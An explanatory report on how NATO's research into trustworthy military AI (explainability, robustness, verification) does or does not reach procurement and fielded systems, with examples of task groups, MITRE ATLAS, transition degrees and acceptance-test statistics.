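# From NATO's Research on Trustworthy AI to the Systems It Fields

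## Who researches, buys and sets standards for AI in NATO

The North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) is a military alliance of 32 countries in Europe and North America. Its members' armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI), mostly machine learning, to label images, track moving objects, search documents and help staff officers plan. Scientists from these countries jointly study how to make such software trustworthy, and NATO publishes some of their work.

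*Trustworthy AI* means AI whose behaviour people can explain, that still works under changed or hostile conditions, and that someone has checked against stated requirements. The scientists who study it do not buy equipment. A NATO agency buys most of the alliance's shared computer systems, and national defence ministries buy nearly everything else, so a finding has to move from one organisation to another before it can affect anything soldiers use. *Transition* is the passage of a research finding into a requirement, test, component or procedure of a system in use.

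### What the terms mean for an image classifier

Take a program that receives photographs from a drone and labels each vehicle in them as a tank, a truck or a civilian car.

Explainability is the degree to which people can learn why a system gave a particular output. For example, when a program labels a vehicle in a photograph "tank", one common method colours the parts of the image that most affected the label. An analyst has some reason to accept the label if the coloured parts are the tracks and the gun barrel. If the mud around the vehicle is coloured instead, the program has probably learned to identify tanks by the mud around them, and it may well miss a tank parked on a road.

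Robustness is a system's ability to keep performing as required when its inputs or surroundings change or come under attack. Suppose the classifier was trained on summer photographs, but in January snow covers the vehicles and the enemy has painted some with patterns meant to mislead it. A good score on winter photographs is weak evidence about the painted vehicles because an enemy, unlike snow, adapts to the classifier.

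Verification means producing evidence that a system meets its stated requirements. If a classifier must miss fewer than one tank in twenty, testers can show it photographs of tanks that weren't used in its training. If it finds every tank, 59 photographs are enough to support the claim with 95% confidence, because a classifier that missed exactly one in twenty would have less than a 5% chance of finding all 59 (0.95 to the power of 59 is about 0.048). If it misses any, the testers need more photographs. The calculation assumes that the test photographs resemble what the classifier will encounter in service. If the requirement doesn't mention snow, a classifier could pass every test and then fail in winter. A research finding may therefore be most useful to a buyer as a better-worded requirement or a harder test, even if it leads to no new software.

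### The scientists

National scientists do this research together through NATO's Science and Technology Organization (STO). The nations pay for most of it. According to the STO's *STO at a Glance* (2022), the experts' national employers fund them directly, and the experts bring national resources to objectives that the participants have agreed on. More than 6,000 scientists are active in the STO, according to NATO's *Science and Technology Organization* (2023). The STO's *Collaborative Programme of Work 2024* (2024) covers nearly 400 research activities, and AI is one subject among many.

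The usual working unit is the research task group, a team of national experts that typically runs for about three years. One such group, SET-322, held its final meeting in March 2026. Paul Thomas of Dstl, the British government's defence laboratory, led the group, whose members came from 12 NATO countries and two NATO agencies. According to Sopra Steria's *NATO SET 322 RTG concludes three years of collaborative research* (2026), the group developed and compared ways of evaluating tracking and fusion algorithms, which follow objects and combine readings from several sensors.

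Such groups produce knowledge, mostly in reports. The STO also advises national governments and the North Atlantic Council, NATO's highest decision-making body. Its job includes promoting the use of research across NATO, but it cannot make anyone act on its advice.

The Centre for Maritime Research and Experimentation in La Spezia, Italy, works differently from the rest of the STO. It is funded by its customers, operates two research ships and builds prototypes for trials at sea. Its results start out closer to a user because a customer has ordered them.

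In 2026 the STO began to reorganise its programme to tie research more closely to military needs, through new "Capability Coordination Groups". This account comes from Tampere Universities' *NATO STO 2026 Challenges Universities to Rethink Their Role*, a blog post that its author wrote with an AI assistant, so its details deserve some caution. If it is right about the aim, the STO's leadership thought the link between research and military needs should be stronger.

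### The buyers, the users and the experimenters

The NATO Communications and Information Agency (NCIA) buys and runs the alliance's shared information systems. According to NATO (2022), its tasks include acquisition, system design, testing and technical support. A board with one representative from each member country oversees the agency and must agree unanimously on fundamental decisions. The agency charges the bodies it serves for its costs and makes no profit. In 2025 it awarded contracts worth €1.27 billion, according to NCIA's *Annual Report 2025*. Unlike an STO task group, an NCIA engineer could propose including a particular robustness test in a contract or an acceptance plan.

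Allied Command Operations is the main military user. It plans and commands NATO's operations from its headquarters, SHAPE, in Belgium. Its staff use the software that NCIA delivers, including Maven Smart System NATO (MSS NATO), a data and AI platform from the American company Palantir.

A second command, Allied Command Transformation, runs experiments, builds prototypes and helps to define the alliance's future requirements. Its *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes AI FELIX, a program that reads incoming correspondence at a headquarters, tags each document and sends it to the right office. The command reports an 80% cut in processing time and has extended the tool to several other NATO commands. AI FELIX shows that a NATO body can take an AI tool from prototype to daily use, but it does office work, where a wrong tag has smaller consequences than a wrong label on a vehicle.

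The Defence Innovation Accelerator for the North Atlantic (DIANA) funds companies, many of them start-ups, whose technology has both civilian and military uses. It also helps them develop their products and gives them access to test centres. By early 2024 its network had grown to 182 test centres in 28 countries, according to *NATO's direct funding arrangements* (2024) from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Unlike the STO, which starts from a research question, DIANA starts from a company's product, and a start-up can complete the programme without reading an STO report.

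The NATO Standardization Office, part of the staff at NATO headquarters, coordinates the drafting of standardization agreements, known as STANAGs. A STANAG binds only the nations that ratify and implement it.

### Who pays, and who could adopt a finding

NATO operates very few weapons or sensors. The exceptions in NATO's *Ecosystem* include fleets of AWACS radar aircraft and RQ-4D surveillance drones. Nations own most of the aircraft, ships and vehicles that might run an image classifier, and they choose when to lend them to NATO operations.

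Spending follows the same pattern. All members pay into NATO's common budgets, which cover its headquarters, its command structure and shared investments such as command and control systems. SIPRI put these budgets at just under €3.8 billion for 2024, about 0.3% of what the members spent on their own militaries the year before. In *The Ankara Summit Declaration* of July 2026, the allies announced more than $50 billion in new procurements.

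For a common-funded system, one set of decisions can apply a finding across the whole alliance. If NCIA required a winter test for an image classifier at NATO's headquarters, every headquarters that used the classifier would benefit. If the same classifier were on a national drone, that nation's defence ministry would decide whether to require the test, though NATO could recommend it or write it into a STANAG. Even when Allied Command Transformation develops options for the allies in 90-day "sprints" under its FLEX programme, it says the choices that follow "remain sovereign national choices".

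A good deal of buying falls between common and national funding, with a group of nations paying for a project and deciding about it together. DIANA is funded this way, as are many purchases through the NATO Support and Procurement Agency, which buys equipment and logistics for its customers. So are the multinational projects that NATO calls High Visibility Projects, and the allies have started more than three dozen of these. The members of a jointly funded project could agree to adopt a research finding, which would then bind only them.

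Outsiders can see only part of this work. SIPRI found that NATO publishes headline figures for the common budgets but nothing comparable for jointly funded programmes, and that it has no access-to-information policy like those of the European Union and the World Bank. NATO withholds information by default. A contract might well contain a robustness clause taken directly from an STO study, and no public document would show it.

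### What the allies promised

The allies adopted their first AI strategy in 2021. In the text that NATO published, they and NATO committed themselves to six Principles of Responsible Use, which apply to every type of military AI they develop or consider for deployment:

- Lawfulness: they will develop and use AI "in accordance with national and international law", including humanitarian and human rights law where it applies.
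- Responsibility and Accountability: people will exercise appropriate judgment and care, and "clear human responsibility shall apply".
- Explainability and Traceability: applications will be "appropriately understandable and transparent", with verification, assessment and validation at NATO level, national level or both.
- Reliability: applications will have "explicit, well-defined use cases", and testing will cover their safety, security and robustness within those uses.
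- Governability: people will be able to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to disengage or switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.
- Bias Mitigation: developers and users will take "proactive steps" to minimise unintended bias in applications and data sets.

The clause on reliability is closest to the subject of the research. It calls for testing and assurance across the "entire life cycle" of an application, "including through established NATO and/or national certification procedures". On a plain reading, a classifier tested at purchase needs testing again if it receives new training data or a new camera. The clause also ties the evidence to the declared use, so results for counting trucks at a depot would not cover identifying tanks at the front. But the allies did not set a pass mark, name a test method or say whether NATO or the nation should certify the application.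 Research on robustness and verification could supply those details.

In the strategy, NATO also promises to carry out "appropriate risk and/or impact assessments" before it deploys AI. In 2022, it set up a Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board (DARB) to put the principles into practice. A certification standard was among the board's first tasks.

In July 2024 the allies revised the strategy. The first outcome NATO listed is a growing range of AI use cases and specific requirements for the "NATO Enterprise", meaning NATO's own headquarters, commands and agencies. The stated purpose is to speed up "their transition to NATO capability development", the process by which NATO plans and obtains what its forces need. For national forces, the allies set a looser goal of taking "measurable steps" to bring AI into suitable equipment through NATO's defence planning process. They also wanted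 the main elements of an alliance-wide system for testing, evaluation, verification and validation, using DIANA's test centres. Three years after promising life-cycle testing, they acknowledged that NATO still needed to better understand which testers, laboratories and certification services existed.

In the revised strategy, "transition" refers to use cases, meaning jobs for AI such as sorting correspondence, and not to research findings on how to make AI safe for those jobs. Neither published text names the STO. This omission may be less significant than it seems, because the document NATO released in 2024 was a short summary. Breaking Defense's *NATO updates AI strategy for the age of ChatGPT* (2024) noted that the full strategy remained unpublished.

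Later commitments have been mostly about speed. In 2025 the allies agreed to find, test and adopt new technological products within 24 months as a general rule. In July 2026 they added that new innovation challenges and experiments should have a route to a contract identified in advance, where this helps to meet essential requirements, according to NATO (2026). These commitments concern products, so the 24-month target does not apply to a new method for testing a classifier, though the method might reach users inside a product or as a condition of buying one. On AI, the leaders' Ankara declaration says only that the allies are "adopting powerful AI models" and does not mention testing them.

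### From a report to a system in use

For a common-funded system, the normal path begins with a military need, which experiments can help define. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Common Funded Capability Delivery Model* (2023) assigns "discovery" experiments to finding requirements and exploring solutions, and later experiments to developing and selecting a solution. An STO report can inform the requirement if the people drafting it know of the report and can turn its conclusions into something a supplier can meet. For example, a contract would need to require that a classifier find 95% of tanks in snow, not just that it be robust.

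The next stage is a Capability Programme Plan, when planners examine and confirm the means best suited to the need (NATO Allied Command Transformation, 2023). NCIA reported that a plan was submitted in September 2025 for one large project, a set of cloud systems for secret data that the agency wants to optimise for AI.

Then NCIA, or a nation acting on NATO's behalf, holds a competition and signs a contract. The supplier builds or adapts the system, and testers check it against the requirements. The experimentation branch of Allied Command Transformation is responsible for acceptance testing before delivery, and future users take part in separate trials. A system for a classified network also needs security accreditation, which is permission to run on that network after an assessment of the system's information security. That assessment doesn't test accuracy, so a classifier that mistakes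 trucks for tanks could still pass.

Users normally start with an initial operational capability, a first version they can rely on for real work, and full operational capability follows. A *fielded system* is both authorised and used for real military work, not just in a trial or demonstration.

The time this takes varies widely. NCIA expects the secret cloud to reach full capability in 2030, about five years after the plan. MSS NATO went from funding approval to operational status in 18 months. A three-year task group that started on the day of that approval would have been halfway through its work when the system entered service.

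National purchases follow similar steps under national rules, with the defence ministry in NCIA's place. Findings may reach these buyers fastest through the scientists themselves, because they still work for their national employers. Dstl, for example, chairs some STO activities and sponsors any British organisation that wants to take part, according to its *UK involvement in NATO science and technology activities*. A Dstl scientist who learns in a task group that a certain kind of classifier fails in snow can tell the British officials who are about to buy one, and NATO may have no record of the conversation.

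## What the published studies offered to system builders

Most of the STO's publicly described work on trustworthy AI since 2010 consists of surveys, demonstrations and recommendations, much of it written by researchers for other researchers or for people who plan research. Only a little came in a form that a supplier or contracts officer could use directly, such as a numerical threshold, a test procedure, a dataset or a piece of code. A general warning, for example that classifiers may fail in snow, is harder to build into a product or contract because a supplier can agree with it and change nothing.

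### A decade of research in one review

In August 2022 the office of NATO's Chief Scientist, who advises the alliance's leaders on science and technology, published *Artificial Intelligence Review* (Granak, Reding and colleagues, 2022), which covers the STO's work on AI between 2010 and 2021. It summarises the studies for a general audience and includes a long annotated bibliography. It was intended to share the results with the wider NATO community, and an appendix on parties interested in AI has an entry for procurement and armaments staff.

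These studies often used AI as a tool rather than studying it. A group that uses a classifier to find sea mines, for example, may learn a lot about finding mines but little about certifying classifiers. The table shows six activities from the review that dealt with data analysis and military decisions. The last column is an inference from each activity's subject and results.

| Activity | Years | What it produced | Likely user |
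|---|---|---|---|
| IST-106, task group | 2011–2014 | A three-stage process for finding, combining and presenting information from many sources | Designers of decision-support tools |
| SAS-111, task group | 2015–2018 | Recommendations on collecting and managing data, and a demonstration of machine learning for electronic warfare data | Deployed NATO headquarters |
| IST-144, task group | 2016–2020 | Demonstrations of software that searches text, images, video and speech, with advice on its design | Designers of intelligence software |
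| IST-160, specialists' meeting | 2017–2018 | Conclusions on the state of AI for military decisions | Research planners |
| IST-173, specialists' meeting | 2018–2020 | A research roadmap | Research planners and military leaders |
| IST-178, workshop | 2019–2020 | Conclusions on data from social media and connected devices | Researchers |

IST-144 came closest to building something. Its members demonstrated software that indexed moving images, recognised events in video and used text to direct a search of pictures, so that a place name in a report might bring up drone footage of that place. They also warned of high false alarm rates in the large data sets typical of defence. A camera that records 25 frames a second produces 90,000 frames an hour, so a detector that wrongly flags one frame in a thousand would give an analyst 90 false alarms an hour. A contract would therefore need to limit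 false alarms per hour as well as errors per frame. The group called for more performance measurements, which would have helped a buyer set that limit.

Much of the engineering in these studies is now out of date. In 2018 the specialists at IST-160 concluded that AI gave high-quality support only for narrow tasks, and that developers could handle mixed media by processing each type separately. General-purpose models now take text and images together and work across many tasks, so a builder would no longer start from that design.

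The specialists' concern about verification has held up better. They found that AI software had become too large and complex for formal analysis, which uses mathematics to prove how a program will behave. This made systems that learn from data hard to verify. They wanted an operator to be able to intervene but recognised that this could slow the response.

Four years later, Granak and colleagues concluded that AI in command systems "remains a heuristic process with no current means to verify the output". A heuristic is a method that usually works but isn't guaranteed to. Taken literally, the statement is too strong, because testers can measure a classifier's error rate on labelled photographs. They can't do this in the field, where an officer has to decide whether to trust the classifier's answer about a single photograph that nobody has labelled yet.

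The same chapter lists robustness, explainability, verification and validation among the research challenges. After more than a decade of work, the STO's scientists still considered these problems unsolved. A procurement official who read the review in 2022 would have learned what to worry about, but not how to test for it.

The national experts who carried out the studies also had no agreed STO-wide vocabulary for AI, as Granak and colleagues acknowledge, so a term could mean different things in different reports. This would cause trouble in a contract. One supplier might promise "robustness" and mean that its classifier works in fog, while another might mean that it resists deliberate attack.

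### How one study led to another

The review shows that research findings were used, mainly by other researchers. Between 2013 and 2016 a task group studied how armed forces could draw intelligence from social media. It found that the forces lacked methods and tools for unstructured data, such as posts and videos, which doesn't fit neatly into a database. An exploratory team, which spends about a year deciding whether a larger study is worthwhile, then took up the problem. It suggested collecting and labelling data and developing tools to detect events in it. IST-144 followed and built its demonstrations.

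IST-144's members then concluded that armed forces would have to prove robustness and accountability before they could trust machine learning. This became the rationale for another task group, IST-169, on how people can understand what algorithms do. Granak and colleagues add that STO research on open-source intelligence has also drawn on this series of studies.

All of this work was useful, because each group began with a clearer problem than the one before it. But for someone who wanted to buy a trustworthy classifier, the studies offered only a list of missing tools in 2016, and a demonstration and a reason for further study in 2020.

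### Who could read the reports

Builders also needed access to the reports. Some STO papers are open to everyone, but most of the research in the review is marked "NATO Unclassified", which doesn't mean public. According to Granak and colleagues, people from allied and partner nations need a personal login from the STO to read these reports. A minority of reports are NATO Restricted or above. The STO's website lists those without the text, and readers must show that they need to know the contents.

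A notice on the review limits it to NATO, member governments, their contractors and other approved recipients, although a copy is now on a public website. These rules would rarely keep a large defence company from getting the reports, because it already has government contracts and staff who know whom to ask. A start-up with a good image classifier but no defence customers might not know that the reports exist.

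### The 2021 symposium

In October 2021 the STO held a symposium called IST-190 on AI, machine learning and big data in hybrid operations, which combine military force with other means such as cyberattacks and disinformation. The symposium produced 34 papers.

*Robustness of Artificial Intelligence for Hybrid Warfare* won the prize for best paper, and a Dutch aerospace research centre also released it as one of its own reports. The paper begins with the needs of military users. Robustness helps to keep a system available and its information intact. Commanders will probably also have to account for what a system recommended and show which sensor readings led to the recommendation. The paper predicts that as systems become more complex, this documentation will approach a "non-human" complexity, presumably meaning that no person could follow it unaided.

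Granak and colleagues give almost the same argument, in almost the same words, as a conclusion of IST-144. Either the same people wrote both texts or one drew on the other. In both cases, the idea had moved from a task group to a prize-winning paper but stayed within the research community.

A builder could act on part of this argument without new science. Each time the system made a recommendation, it could log the recommendation, the sensor readings and the model version, so that an investigator could repeat the calculation after an accident. The log would not show why the model gave more weight to one reading than another.

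The paper also distinguishes reducible uncertainty from irreducible uncertainty. If a drone photographs a vehicle from so far away that it fills only four pixels, a tank and a truck may look identical, and no amount of training will separate them. If the photograph is sharp but shows a type of tank missing from the training data, adding photographs of that type should reduce the uncertainty.

Engineers often tell the two apart by training several classifiers on different samples of the data and comparing their answers. For the four-pixel vehicle, each classifier might give a 50% chance that it is a tank. For the new tank, half of them might give 95% and the other half 5%. The average is 50% for both vehicles, but the classifiers disagree only about the new tank. This helps a buyer choose a remedy, because better cameras or lower flights would help with the four-pixel vehicle, while more training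 data would help with the new tank.

The paper surveys the conditions that a model may need to withstand and links robustness metrics to decisions at several phases of a system's life. It suited people planning development and testing, who could compare its survey with their own plans. But the symposium's technical evaluator judged that the paper presented no new methods, so any contract test based on it would have to come from the earlier work it surveys, and the buyer would still have to choose a pass mark.

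The evaluator also noted that a study of explainability had used chess moves as a stand-in for military operations. Chess is convenient for an experiment because both players see the whole board, the rules stay the same, and a program can judge every move. Staff officers work with missing and false information, and may never find out whether another plan would have worked better. People might accept good advice about chess for reasons that don't apply to advice about moving a brigade. A builder would need to repeat such a study with officers and a realistic planning task before relying on it.

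### Machine learning for cyber defence

One task group, IST-163, worked from 2018 to 2022 on deep learning for cyber defence. Deep learning uses neural networks with many layers, and a defender can train one to recognise normal traffic on a computer network and flag anything unusual. According to *STO-TR-IST-163 Deep Machine Learning for Cyber Defense*, a summary from Belgium's Royal Military Academy, the group's explicit aims were to find the gaps between civilian products and military needs and to pursue the transfer of the most promising technologies to the military.

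The group compared current practice with guidelines from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose computer security advice is widely used. This was practical because a contract can cite a NIST guideline by name. A buyer could cite one without the STO's help, but the group could add an assessment of where existing techniques fell short of the guidelines and where military networks needed something more.

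It also examined how NATO countries could share data, methods and models. Defenders need examples of attacks to train a detector, but a country that shares its network records may reveal its own weaknesses. It can instead share a trained model, which an ally can use without seeing the records, although an attacker can sometimes recover parts of the training data from the model.

IST-163's main product was a technical report on the uses of deep learning, practical implementations and open problems. The report's most likely users were the cyber defence staff of NATO and its members. The academy's summary mentions no shared dataset, released code or minimum detection rate. The full report may contain one of these, and some members may have taken a tool home. Public sources state the group's aim of transferring technology, but evidence that it transferred any is much harder to find.

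The group finished its work in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared. Attackers and defenders now both use language models, so anyone buying a cyber defence tool would need newer tests than a report from that year could supply.

### Two exploratory teams led by MITRE

Two exploratory teams on AI began work at a meeting in Paris in March 2023. Staff of MITRE, an American non-profit that does research for the US government, led both teams. More than ten countries and NATO bodies backed the proposals, according to Trifiletti's article on MITRE's own website, *NATO Leverages MITRE's AI Expertise*.

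Eric Bloedorn and Diane Kotras led the team on speeding up AI adoption. They started from MITRE's AI maturity model, which helps an organisation assess whether it is ready to use AI. It covers whether the organisation has suitable policies and data, staff to operate the tools, and a budget for maintenance. The team wanted to adapt the model so that groups within NATO could compare their progress.

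These questions are about the buyer, so a headquarters could score well and still buy a classifier that fails in snow. The model therefore can't replace a product test, but it might prevent some failures. Without a maintenance budget, for instance, nobody will retrain the classifier when the enemy starts using a new vehicle.

Christina Liaghati and Keith Manville led the other team, which worked on the security of AI systems. They built its work around ATLAS, a MITRE knowledge base of the ways attackers have targeted AI. Liaghati described a case from ATLAS in DefenseScoop's *NATO taps MITRE to lead AI adoption and assurance ‘exploratory teams’*. Two people exploited a weakness in the Shanghai tax authority's use of facial recognition and stole $77 million over two and a half years. ATLAS breaks such an attack into specific actions so that a defender can look for a way to block each one.

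The team was preparing examples of this kind for NATO's own uses of AI. It also wanted to develop exercises in which friendly experts attack a system to find its weaknesses. An early priority was a safe way to share information about attacks. Liaghati told DefenseScoop that executives at Microsoft and Google felt unable to warn each other about a flaw that probably affected both companies.

NATO planned to use both teams' findings in the next update of its AI strategy, then due in 2023. The revised strategy came out in July 2024. Its call for an alliance-wide testing system fits both teams' aims, but the public summary doesn't show whether their findings influenced it.

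The security team seems to have led to a longer project, and its leaders had hoped it would grow into a research task group. By November 2024, *MITRE ATLAS* (Liaghati, 2024), the synopsis of a conference talk in Melbourne, referred to "our NATO Research Task Group", open to close partners of the alliance such as Australia. There is no similar public sign that the adoption team led to a task group, though Kotras has remained active in NATO's research on AI.

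Outside NATO, MITRE also worked to share information about attacks. *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (Colter, Bendelac and colleagues, 2024) described a project to report AI incidents quickly and so spread knowledge of new weaknesses. Liaghati and Manville were among the five authors. MITRE's partner was the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, which does security research with member companies. The Center (2026) reported that this phase of the research had ended with the April 2026 updates to ATLAS. The contributors included the security company CrowdStrike and the banks JPMorganChase and Lloyds.

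ATLAS is probably the most usable resource in this report for someone writing a contract. It is public and still updated, and it describes attack techniques and defences against them. A buyer could require a supplier to report which of these techniques it had tried against its classifier and what happened. The buyer would still have to decide how many successful attacks to tolerate.

NATO's research deserves only limited credit for this. MITRE began building ATLAS with Microsoft and about a dozen other companies around 2020, roughly three years before the exploratory team met. The team helped bring an existing tool to NATO's attention, and its discussions may have shaped later versions. If an ATLAS-based test appeared in a NATO contract, it would be hard to tell whether the test came through the STO, a supplier or an engineer who had found the website.

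### The newer groups

Some recent work by NATO's Science & Technology Organization (STO) has moved closer to military users. Its task group IST-192 studied how an AI tool affects decisions in a command setting. The group's prototype, ANTICIPE, automatically extracts and processes the information a commander needs from all parts of a military operation. *2024 NATO STO Highlights* reports that ANTICIPE was the first AI-based decision aid in a NATO exercise on collective defence.

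The exercise let the researchers analyse the operators' trust in the tool, situational awareness, mental workload and how well they worked with the software. It was a clear advance on chess because military staff used the tool for a task that resembled their own work, and a builder could borrow the measurements for future user trials. Trust is useful only when the tool is reliable. An officer who trusts a wrong answer may feel less burdened and more confident, so a buyer would need to measure accuracy alongside trust. The exercise was a trial and doesn't show that any headquarters adopted ANTICIPE for real operations.

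Other groups aimed their work at people who write standards. SAS-158 designed a method for planning the use of many sensors across a network and tested it in simulated scenarios. The NATO Science & Technology Organization credits the group with contributing to the standardisation of such planning. IST-176 examined existing STANAGs while studying how to connect civilian devices to military command systems. Its experiments used MQTT, a published protocol for exchanging messages. A contract can require a supplier to support MQTT, and a tester can check this quickly. Both groups worked mainly on making equipment work together, where engineers can agree on a message format. It is harder to agree on when a classifier is robust enough, because that depends on where it will operate and how much harm a mistake could cause.

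On 14 January 2026 the STO released a study of meaningful human control, the principle that people should keep real influence over what a military AI system does. A task group under the Human Factors and Medicine Panel wrote the study, which sets out methods for ensuring appropriate oversight, according to the trade publication GovConExec. Its obvious users are the people who design operating procedures and training. A method of oversight could become a contract requirement if it specified, for example, how much time an operator should get to cancel an action.

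Security has remained a prominent subject. In October 2025 the STO held a symposium, IST-210, on AI security and assurance for military systems, in McLean, Virginia. The NATO S&T Journal then invited longer versions of selected papers for a special issue planned for autumn 2026, with Kotras as one of the guest editors. The editors asked for substantial revisions, such as new experiments, comparisons and robustness assessments. Such additions would give builders more to work with than a conference survey, particularly if authors also released their data and code. The journal is open access, so a start-up can read the articles without an STO login, although authors must first get their employers or governments to clear the articles for release.

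The groups that study evaluation may be the most useful to buyers. SET-322's work on tracking software is close to what a tester needs, because a buyer must decide how to score two trackers before comparing them. One tracker might briefly lose a vehicle while another confuses two vehicles, and the buyer has to decide how much each mistake should count.

SAS-SCI-207 is attempting something similar for language models. It aims to create a standardised framework for assessing them in military settings, according to the Royal Military Academy's *NATO STO RTG SAS-SCI-207*. The older research on classifiers only partly helps. Testers can count the tanks that a classifier misses, but a language model's summary of an intelligence report may contain no errors and still omit the most important fact. A useful framework would need realistic documents, agreed scoring rules and a way to keep the test material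 out of the models' training data. If the group publishes these, a contracts officer could cite them directly.

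## What counts as a finding reaching a fielded system

If a contracts officer cites an STO test framework in a tender, the research has influenced a procurement. It may still not have reached a fielded system, because the supplier might never run the test or the buyer might cancel the order. Anyone counting such cases first has to decide whether a citation in a tender is enough.

The United States has counted technology transitions without a shared definition of success. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal spending for Congress, and its *Defense Technology Development* (2013) covers 20 Pentagon programmes that help move technology from laboratories to the armed forces. The programmes with data reported 545 successful transitions in three years, but they defined success differently. GAO's figures for the individual programmes add up to 348 technologies that went to a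 programme buying or developing equipment and 76 that went straight to forces in the field. The other 121 went to organisations such as test centres and companies, often for more development. By the strictest definition, only 76 of the 545 had clearly reached a user.

Agencies can disagree about whether a project counts as a transition. DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, counted a project on keeping algae and barnacles off ships because it had moved to further development. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) didn't count it because the funding had ended, according to Nextgov's *Watchdog* (2015).

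NATO's *Rapid Adoption Action Plan* (2025) has a clearer end point. It measures adoption from when someone identifies a need until allied forces have acquired and integrated a new product. But the plan covers products, not findings about how they fail.

A transition, as defined earlier, ends in a requirement, test, component or procedure of a system in use. To show that one happened, an observer needs to name the finding and the system, and show that the finding changed the system or how people test or operate it. The system must also do real military work. The claim "NATO's research made its AI more robust" doesn't qualify, because it includes no specific finding or system.

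### Five degrees of transition

A finding can also partly reach a fielded system. The table shows five degrees of this, using the example of a finding that a certain kind of classifier misses tanks in snow. The scale is this reference's own, and NATO doesn't use it.

| Degree | What has happened | Example | Likely public trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Knowledge | Experts carry the finding into their jobs | A scientist warns colleagues who are about to buy a classifier | A conference biography or an interview |
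| 2. Guidance | An official handbook or policy cites the finding | A handbook recommends testing with winter photographs | The handbook's reference list |
| 3. Requirement | A contract, standard or binding procedure contains it | A contract says the classifier must find 95% of tanks in snow | A tender or a published standard |
| 4. Acceptance test | A test based on it decides whether the buyer accepts the system | The buyer refuses any classifier that fails the winter test | A test plan or report with a pass mark |
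| 5. Component | Something built from it runs in the system | The classifier uses a training method from the research | Release notes or a list of software components |

Only a requirement, an acceptance test or a component fully meets the definition, and only once the system is in use. Knowledge and guidance are partial transitions because, although they often lead to the other three, an official can hear the warning and read the handbook but still buy the same classifier.

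An acceptance test must be able to stop a purchase. If officers review the winter results but would accept the classifier whatever its score, they have run an experiment rather than an acceptance test. A requirement can also have no effect if the buyer waives it when the supplier falls short.

The degrees describe how closely a finding is tied to a system, not how much good it does. One sentence in a handbook might persuade several countries to test in winter, while a new component might make a classifier slower and no more accurate. A finding can also skip degrees, as when a programmer copies published code straight into a product.

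Partial transitions matter for the STO because much of its work is advice, and counting only components would miss most of what its scientists set out to do. In its science and technology strategy, NATO (2025) lists "evidence-based advice" as a result of its research, alongside military capabilities and partnerships.

### Why mature technology can go unused

Defence ministries already have a nine-level scale for new technology, the *technology readiness level* (TRL). NASA developed it in the 1970s and the Pentagon formally endorsed it in 2001, according to the US Department of Defense's *Technology Readiness Assessment Guidebook* (2023). Under the department's definitions, level 1 means that researchers have observed basic principles. At level 4, a component works in a laboratory. At level 6, a prototype works in a relevant environment, and at level 7 it works in an operational one. At level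 9, the finished system has worked in real missions. The Pentagon generally expects a technology to reach at least level 6 before including it in a new acquisition programme.

A technology readiness level (TRL) describes how mature a technology is, while the five degrees describe how a finding has affected a particular system. A program that corrects images for snow could reach level 7 in trials without anyone ever buying it. The finding that snow causes errors isn't a device and has no obvious TRL, but it could go into a contract next week.

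GAO found that technology ready for users could still go unused, sometimes because nobody had recognised its potential or because the programme that might have used it wouldn't pay for the last stages of development. GAO's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2015) examined ten DARPA programmes chosen at random. Military or commercial demand was one of the two most important factors in success, and it was generally present when a programme began. Ten cases are few, but the result makes sense because a better classifier is unlikely to be adopted if no one has asked for one.

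A mature component may also be incompatible with the system around it. For instance, snow-correction software might need raw camera data when the headquarters receives only compressed video. The Pentagon's guidebook lists separate scales for integration and for the readiness of a whole system. NATO acknowledged in its strategy that putting technology into use quickly also requires money and coordination "at a level that does not exist in NATO at this time".

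A high technology readiness level doesn't make a system trustworthy either. A classifier could reach level 9 through successful missions in summer and then start missing tanks in winter.

### When a system only resembles the research

A fielded system may have exactly the feature that NATO's scientists wanted without their research having influenced it. According to the prize-winning robustness paper of 2021, commanders would have to show which sensor readings led to a recommendation. A software company might already record which inputs led to each recommendation because its banking customers have to satisfy auditors. If NATO's headquarters used that software, it would benefit from the records, but the research would not be the reason they existed.

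To judge whether research influenced a system, an observer has to ask what the system would have been like without it. Nobody can see that directly, but dates help. Research reported in 2024 didn't influence a feature that the supplier was already selling in 2022, unless the supplier had seen earlier results. It also matters whether the supplier could read the report, since many STO reports require a login.

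The best evidence is often an unusual detail that appears in both the research and later documents. If an STO study tested classifiers with exactly 40% of each vehicle under snow, and a later contract used the same figure, coincidence would be unlikely. A contract that asked for "robust performance in all weather" would be weaker evidence, because someone who had never read the study could have written it.

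### What 59 photographs can prove

An acceptance test can leave important questions open even when it looks precise. In the earlier example, 59 photographs in which the classifier missed no tanks were enough to show, with 95% confidence, that it finds at least 95% of them.

The number comes from a short calculation. If a classifier finds the tank in each photograph with probability p, and the photographs are independent, it finds all n tanks with probability pⁿ. The buyer wants a classifier that finds 95% or fewer to have at most a 5% chance of a perfect score:

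0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.95) ≈ 58.4

The inequality sign reverses because ln(0.95) is negative, and the buyer rounds up to 59. Quality Digest calls this the success run theorem. If a contract requires 99% success, the number rises to 299, which Process Excellence Network's *Pocket Stats, part 3* also gives. For 99.9%, it is 2,995.

"95% confidence" means that a classifier that is too weak would pass the test at most 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that a classifier that passes has a 95% probability of being good enough, because that probability also depends on how good such classifiers usually are.

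A supplier's classifier that finds 99% of tanks, well above the requirement, would still fail this test about 45% of the time, because 0.99 to the power of 59 is about 0.55. If the buyer instead permits one miss and uses 93 photographs, the same classifier's chance of passing rises to about 76%, and the buyer keeps the same confidence. *Binomial Distribution* (Collins, 2010), a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, describes the same trade-off for a 90% requirement, between 29 trials with no failures and 46 with one.

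The buyer must choose the rule before the test begins and count every attempt. If a supplier could retake the test with new photographs after each failure, a classifier that found exactly 95% of tanks would have about an even chance of passing within 14 attempts.

The trials must also be independent. A camera running at 25 frames a second captures 59 frames of one tank in less than two and a half seconds, and the buyer learns little more from them than from a single photograph. The photographs must be a random sample of what the classifier will see in service, with correct labels. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the US Air Force, makes the related point that measurements of a model are valid for operations only if the data represent defined conditions of deployment.

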